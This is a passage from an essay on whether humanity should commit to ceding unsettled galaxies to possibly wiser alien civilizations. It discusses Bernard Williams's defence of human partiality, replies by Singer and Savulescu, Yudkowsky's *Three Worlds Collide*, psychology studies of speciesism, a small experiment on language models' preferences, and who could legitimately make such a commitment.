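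The clause could also be a mistake. For example, its tests could favour aliens who share a human blind spot. Forethought recommends that major international laws and treaties, particularly those on digital rights and space resources, expire unless governments reauthorize them. It also suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, so that nobody settles the question too early. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that an AI's initial instructions should avoid irreversible steps. A reserve mostly meets that standard, because later generations could still cede it, keep it empty or use it. However, its stars would keep burning in the meantime, so waiting would use up some of their fuel.

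### Later generations who refuse

If later generations can revise a clause, they can also abandon it. They may lose their selfish reasons for following fair rules once they know how strong they are, as Bostrom warned about cosmic norms.

Suppose that two civilizations will one day divide 100 galaxies, with 90 for the stronger and 10 for the weaker, and that neither knows which it will be. If each values galaxies by the square root of their number and thinks it has an equal chance of being the stronger, it can expect

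½√90 + ½√10 ≈ 6.3.

Under a rule that the stronger side gives ten galaxies to the weaker, it can expect

½√80 + ½√20 ≈ 6.7.

Both sides would prefer to have the rule, but once they meet, the stronger side would lose about 6 percent of its satisfaction by keeping it and would be tempted to refuse. So people may be more willing to commit to it before they know how strong they will be.

Self-interest supports an early commitment to defer only under two conditions. First, each added galaxy has to matter less than the one before, since a civilization that values every galaxy equally would expect 50 galaxies either way. Second, the other civilization has to make the same commitment, since a civilization that committed alone could expect about 6.1, which is worse than having no rule. Two civilizations that have never met can't sign an agreement, so each would have to rely on evidence that others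 like it make similar commitments, as in evidential cooperation. Moral reasons for committing early don't depend on either condition.

Committing early also lets people agree on a test before they know its results. Arbital describes two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both might accept one that works out the answer from evidence. Similarly, people who would argue bitterly about giving galaxies to a particular species might agree on how to test any species, as long as none had yet asked for them.

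The founders could also reduce later generations' reasons for refusing. Nobody would live in the reserve, so nobody would lose a home in a transfer. Settlers who stopped a transfer could not keep the galaxies, so they would have little reason to pretend that a source had failed. Machines with fixed instructions could guard the reserve and open it only under the terms of the clause.

If our descendants could easily reprogram those machines, the first generation that wanted the galaxies would do so, but if nobody could, a badly written clause would last as long as the machines did. Our descendants might require separate settlements to agree before anyone changed the instructions, but settlements that want the same galaxies could agree to break the promise. Once settlements in separate groups of galaxies had lost contact with each other, those in each group could do as they liked with whatever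 reserve they still held.

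## Whether humans would accept the commitment

People might refuse to adopt a deference clause even if they believed that some alien values were better than their own. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of refusing in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006.

### Williams and the managerial aliens

Williams denies that the universe has a point of view from which some things matter more than others. He thinks critics of favouring humans overlook that someone can put humans first because humans are more important to *us*, without believing that they are more important in any absolute sense. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, that is enough for us to send help, without asking how intelligent they are.

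The critics call this "speciesism" and compare it to racism and sexism. Williams replies that when racists had to defend themselves, they relied on false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "It's a human being" seems to be a reason that needs no such support. He grants that favouring humans could still be a prejudice, but he thinks the critics' alternative has no better foundation. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that killing a person is worse than killing most animals because persons are self-aware and rational. Williams asks why those properties should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, we value being human too. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the critics are again appealing to the universe's point of view.

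Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and far better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture makes societies unstable, so they propose to manage human affairs and painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. He thinks people already have this ethical idea of loyalty to humanity but rarely need to state it, because no other animal on Earth can argue back.

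Williams accepts that if humans and aliens had to live together, and shared moral principles that condemned human peculiarities, the collaborators would be right by those principles. But he adds that the aliens might conclude that things would never go well in this part of the universe until humans were gone. Collaborators who hesitated then could not be sure that their reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left.

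Williams's argument counts against some reasons for deferring more than others. If the universe has no point of view, no aliens can be closer to it, and Williams would probably have seen the cosmic host as another imaginary higher authority. But he allows that we might one day meet creatures whose opinion of us we could respect. Their opinion could then matter to us even though the universe has none. The human point of view also doesn't settle which side to take. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of university teaching notes, points out that people who side with nonhumans also do so from a human point of view.

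### Singer's and Savulescu's replies

Singer accepts the conclusion that Williams hoped would put people off. In a 2009 reply, which the philosopher Christopher Grau quotes in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Singer says the courageous answer is "I'm on the side that does what is right." He considers it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find no alternative to removing our species. But if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should agree to it.

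Singer's answer is consistent, but it assumes that the judge is fair and well informed, and real people would doubt that. Someone could agree with him completely and still reject every alien who claimed to be that judge. His position is easier to act on when a mistake would do less harm. A person might need near-certainty to accept human extinction but much less to give up a few empty galaxies.

Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu also defend the ideal of an impartial observer who cares equally about everyone. Williams had argued that anyone who took on all the world's suffering would find it unbearable and would want to destroy the planet. They answer that such an observer would take on all the world's happiness too. Grau doubts that the happiness would help. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, he recalls, Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would make everyone happy if it required torturing one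 child to death, and Alyosha says no. Grau concedes that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one. Still, if a sane person could not take up the impartial view even briefly, an alien civilization's greater impartiality would be a doubtful reason for deferring to it.

In a 2010 essay, Savulescu argues that species membership is as arbitrary as race, because it depends only on genes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half of all humans are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we probably wouldn't mind, and concludes that species is not what we care about. Grau answers that the ordinary idea of a human being is not a biological one, and that we would still think of our silicon neighbours as human.

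Savulescu has more trouble with the aliens. He says that a human could resist being killed for the sake of a better world out of self-interest. Grau objects that this doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether people without any special loyalty to humans could justify resistance *morally*. Savulescu also doesn't address the harder case, in which the aliens want to manage us rather than kill us. Elsewhere in the essay, he allows that we might have reason to create or save vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

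If being human depends on whom we recognize as one of us, as Grau's reply about silicon suggests, loyalty need not follow ancestry. After a million years of redesigning themselves, our descendants might seem stranger to us than some aliens would. People asked today to set aside galaxies for aliens would then be choosing between their own descendants and aliens, both of them strangers.

### Does loyalty extend to empty galaxies?

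The aliens in Williams's example live among humans and change them, whereas ceding an empty galaxy changes nobody. If two species were too different to live together, Williams thinks the best they could do might be to agree not to attack each other and to "co-exist at a distance", which would leave human peculiarities as they were. A civilization that ceded distant galaxies and kept its own would be doing much the same, so his argument gives it little reason to refuse. The argument gives a stronger reason against giving aliens a vote on how humans live, and the strongest reason against adopting alien values at home or dying out.

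It is harder to defend extending the loyalty to the claim that humanity loses whenever it might have had another galaxy and didn't. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that people can reasonably keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with a better one. On Cohen's view, if we could build a more beautiful Great Pyramid only by demolishing the old one, we would have some reason to leave the old one standing. People also value things because of a shared history, as a family might keep a worn dining table that a dead relative made.

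Both reasons support keeping Earth and any galaxy where our descendants have lived for a long time. They don't support keeping a galaxy that nobody from Earth has visited, because it contains nothing of ours to preserve and we share no history with it.

Pugh and colleagues also describe the limits of partiality. You may save your drowning brother instead of two drowning strangers, but you may not save one stranger instead of two because he belongs to your race. Partiality therefore needs a valuable relationship to justify it, and it is not obvious that people alive today have one with every human who might ever live. Even when partiality is justified, sufficiently high stakes for others can outweigh it, as Cohen conceded about his own view.

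In the ceding model, our descendants could favour their own kind fairly strongly and still give away about a quarter of the universe within reach. Suppose they count a good result for their own people as worth twice as much as an equally good result for aliens. That halves *a*, the worth of a galaxy under alien control. In the case where they are 40 percent confident in alien values, *a* falls from 1.23 to about 0.62. If they add up value galaxy by galaxy, they cede nothing instead of everything. If they use separate square roots for each set of values, they cede 27 percent instead of 60.

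*Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter* (Baum 2010) considers encounters between civilizations whose ethics value everyone equally. The outcome depends on whether the two civilizations need the same resources, value the same things, use resources equally well and can destroy each other. They might ignore each other or cooperate, one might sacrifice itself for the other, or both might race to be the first to commit suicide. Few people would vote for a principle of complete impartiality that could lead their civilization to sacrifice itself, but a commitment limited to empty galaxies would not require them to accept that principle.

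### A story about refusing

Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) explores how much people might sacrifice rather than defer to alien values. A human starship meets two alien species near an exploded star. The Babyeaters regard eating most of their own children as the heart of morality, though the children are conscious and suffer terribly. The Superhappies, who are far more advanced than humans or the Babyeaters, have almost eliminated suffering among themselves and are horrified that humans let their children feel pain.

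The Superhappies offer a compromise in which every species changes. The Babyeaters would eat their children only before the children became conscious. Humans would no longer feel bodily pain, embarrassment or the miseries of romance. The Superhappies would adopt some human values in return, and both they and humans would begin to bear and eat children who were not yet conscious.

Yudkowsky wrote two endings, which he calls normal and true. In the normal ending, the Superhappies carry out the change, and some people kill themselves to avoid it. In the true ending, the crew cut the Superhappies' only route to the rest of humanity by blowing up the star of a human colony, which kills billions of people.

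By refusing, the humans protect the existence of people who can still be hurt as humans are and who have not come to want what the Babyeaters want, rather than territory or lives. Williams's resisters would understand this, but anyone who thinks only suffering matters would find it monstrous. The humans' position is also less consistent than it looks, because they had been planning to force the Babyeaters to stop eating their children. They could argue that those children are victims who never agreed to be eaten, but the Superhappies could make the same argument about human children, who never agreed to feel pain.

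If the Superhappies had asked only for half of the stars that humans had not yet visited, most readers would find it absurd to sacrifice a colony to refuse. Refusal seems reasonable in the story because the Superhappies threaten human nature rather than human expansion. But it is only a story, and Yudkowsky designed it to make both endings painful.

### How people weigh humans against animals

Experiments give better evidence of what people would accept, though psychologists have mostly asked about animals. The psychologist Lucius Caviola observes that people value dogs more than pigs, horses more than cows, and their own species by far the most.

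*Humans First* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) tests whether people favour humans because humans have greater mental abilities or just because they are human. Its six studies had 2,217 participants in total. Most participants prioritised humans over animals even when the animals were described as having equal or more advanced mental abilities. Mental ability made some difference, but participants thought it mattered more for animals than for humans.

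Many participants also thought that every creature should put its own species first. That is close to Williams's view that humans matter more to humans. Others thought that humans were worth more in an absolute sense, which Williams considered an illusion. People who think every species should put itself first would presumably not resent aliens for favouring their own kind, but they might also see no reason to give them anything.

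An earlier paper, *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019), measured speciesism with a questionnaire. People who scored high on it tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia. This is some evidence against the contrast Williams drew, but it doesn't refute him, because he was comparing how people justify these attitudes, not whether the same people hold them.

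The preference for humans seems to be partly learned. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks, Caviola and two colleagues asked 622 children and adults whom to save in an emergency. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs. Children aged five to nine often chose several dogs over one human. A future society might therefore weaken or strengthen this preference by what it teaches its children.

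None of these experiments describes beings more moral than humans. The closest they come to Williams's aliens is an animal with greater mental abilities than a human, which would not necessarily be wiser. The experiments also mainly concern helping or saving individuals, not dividing unused territory. The results suggest that evidence of aliens' greater intelligence would not be enough to make people defer to them. They are much weaker evidence about whether people would give up empty galaxies.

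*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) may be more relevant to that question. It asked people to compare how bad three outcomes would be: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about 23 percent of the British sample thought the second and third outcomes differed more than the first and second. Among people told that humanity would go on to a far better future if it survived, about 77 percent thought so. People apparently gave little thought to the distant future until someone described it to them.

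Opinion about ceding galaxies might be just as sensitive to wording. Most people might agree to it if a campaigner said that nobody would have to give up anything they had, then change their minds when an opponent described the trillions of descendants who would never be born. A vote taken after only one of these speeches would be poor evidence of what people would want after hearing both.

### What language models choose

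A follow-up experiment by the writer of the 2026 response to Bostrom tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Language models also wrote the experiment's 30 scenarios, which were based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each scenario, the model being tested chose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering, and following what the cosmic host would want.

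The models answered once without guidance and again after reading a "constitution", a document describing how a superintelligence should behave. The constitutions came from six simulated delegates with different ethical outlooks, who each amended a 37-clause text based on principles that the AI company Anthropic had published. One constitution stated 10 percent confidence that a cosmic host exists, and another stated 90 percent. Another version left out aliens and human welfare and kept only ideas from decision theory, such as following the policy that one would want all similar agents to follow. The experimenter ran most of these tests three times.

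| Model | Constitution | Chose the cosmic option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% confidence in a host | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | none | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% confidence in a host | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90% confidence in a host | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | decision theory only | 43% |

Without a constitution, Claude Opus 4.6 chose human welfare 53 percent of the time and reducing suffering 40 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked the cosmic option last more often than any other model did.

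These numbers are weak evidence about how future AI would behave. Three runs of the same 30 scenarios give 90 answers, so 7 percent is about six answers. Language models wrote the scenarios, so the test may partly measure how one model continues another's science fiction. The models also read their constitution just before answering, and training a model on the same document might produce a very different result.

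It is also unclear how well the models understood what they read. In a separate discussion between three models, Gemini 3 Pro twice said that the 10 percent constitution expressed much higher confidence, and in one run it accused the others of inventing a more comfortable document. However, removing every mention of aliens increased Gemini's preference for the cosmic option, so it was probably not just reacting to words like "cosmic". That version also lacked the other constitutions' strict priority on preventing suffering, though, which might explain the increase.

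The experimenter also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026. The 90 percent constitution raised its choice of the cosmic option by 12 percentage points, compared with 17 for the older model. Because two successive versions differed that much, the results are a poor guide to models released since, let alone to a superintelligence. Perhaps the most useful finding is that changing the document moved Gemini 3 Pro from 3 percent to 43 percent, so an AI's willingness to defer may depend mostly on who writes its instructions.

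The experiment provides no evidence about human opinion, because no humans took part. Language models learn from human writing, but their developers then train them to prefer certain kinds of answers. When Claude puts human welfare first, that may reflect Anthropic's choices as much as public opinion.

### The objection from politics

In another part of the same experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated Bostrom's proposal. One was told to be slightly more sympathetic to it, but had largely given up by about the 24th turn. One objection in the transcript is that appealing to a cosmic host is a way of escaping politics. Critics have long made a similar complaint that talk of "aligning" AI with human values can sound neutral while hiding the question of whose values will prevail.

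Somebody would have to say what the host wants before an instruction to follow its wishes could settle people's disagreements about what to do with the cosmos. Whoever did so would gain enormous power without having to defend their own values. European kings who claimed to rule by divine right similarly answered their critics by appealing to a higher authority.

This objection is most serious for civilizations that our descendants know only by inference, because those civilizations can never contradict their interpreters. The records of a dead civilization would be somewhat safer, because rival scholars could check each other's readings. Living aliens could speak for themselves. Williams remarks that oppressed human groups come of age politically when they no longer depend on sympathetic members of the oppressing group. He also thinks that anyone who met intelligent aliens and asked only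 how *we* should treat *them* would have seriously underestimated the problem. Deference to living aliens might therefore result from a long political argument in which the aliens took part.

Deferring can also be a political choice. Many democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates because they expect it to do better than politicians who want to win the next election. This is still political, since a legislature decides what the bank should aim at and can take its powers back. A deference clause could work similarly up to the first transfer, but no legislature could take back a galaxy once aliens had settled it. The clause sketched earlier also does not say who would appoint its panels, and people would probably fight over that more than over anything else in it.

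Leaving the decision entirely to human politics also has a flaw, because a just process, as Baum and Owe point out, should arguably consider everyone a decision affects, not only those who take part in it. Decisions about the cosmos would affect future people, other species and perhaps aliens, almost none of whom could take part. Baum and Owe think the best available remedy may be to appoint proxies for them. A deference clause would give aliens something like a proxy, so it might make a human decision fairer. The objection from politics does not rule out such a clause, but it does give people good reason to reject one that a small group had written on the supposed authority of aliens.

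### Who could answer for humanity

The nearest thing to an existing rule about who speaks for humanity covers messages rather than territory. It is in the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), which revises the principles for scientists who detect signs of alien intelligence. The University of Manchester announced in June 2026 that its astronomer Michael Garrett had led the revision, and the Academy says more than 350 researchers contributed. Under the principles, scientists should still not reply to an alien civilization without broad international consultation, including through the United Nations, according to the SETI Institute's announcement, *Beyond Disclosure Day*. The Academy also plans a permanent committee on the legal, ethical and social consequences of a detection.

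These principles have little force. Denning, Garrett and colleagues describe the original 1989 version as a voluntary framework, and the new one is a guide for people and institutions involved in the scientific search. A government or a billionaire with a large transmitter could ignore it. A rule that everyone must be consulted also does not require their consent or settle what happens when they disagree.

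The public doesn't agree on who should decide either. For *SETI and Democracy* (2021), Peter Hatfield and Leah Trueblood asked about 2,000 people in Britain who should decide how humanity responds to an alien message. About 39 percent chose a team of scientists, 15 percent elected representatives, 11 percent a worldwide referendum, and 11 percent an assembly of randomly selected citizens. Most of the rest didn't know. People are unlikely to find it easier to agree on who may give away a million galaxies.

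No present institution could give away galaxies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty over any part of space, so governments arguably have none to cede. A new treaty could reserve some, but it would bind only the countries that joined. They would probably want the right to leave, which the 1967 treaty allows on one year's notice.

In practice, whoever sent out the first settlers, or built the AI that directed them, might bind everyone else without any right to do so. Baum and Owe worry that rival groups could go to war over who gets to make such choices, perhaps with nuclear weapons. A reserve might make such a war slightly less likely, because two groups that each feared the other's values might both prefer that some galaxies belong to nobody.

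Even a unanimous generation would have doubtful authority over the next. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. On his view, each generation would have to adopt the commitment afresh. Suppose that each lasts 25 years and has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping it. The chance that the commitment survives for a million years, or 40,000 generations, is

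0.999^40,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁸,

which is effectively zero. For even odds of lasting that long, the chance of repeal would have to be below about one in 58,000 per generation. Much longer lives would help, because there would be fewer generations to persuade, but a million years is only the minimum time that the sample clause allows for its first review.

A commitment to leave a region of space to aliens would need no further enforcement if nobody from Earth had set out for it before it passed out of reach, because later generations could not reverse the decision. Any aliens near enough could then settle the region. Until that point, however, everyone would have to hold back, and a single group that launched its own ships could settle the region against everyone else's wishes.
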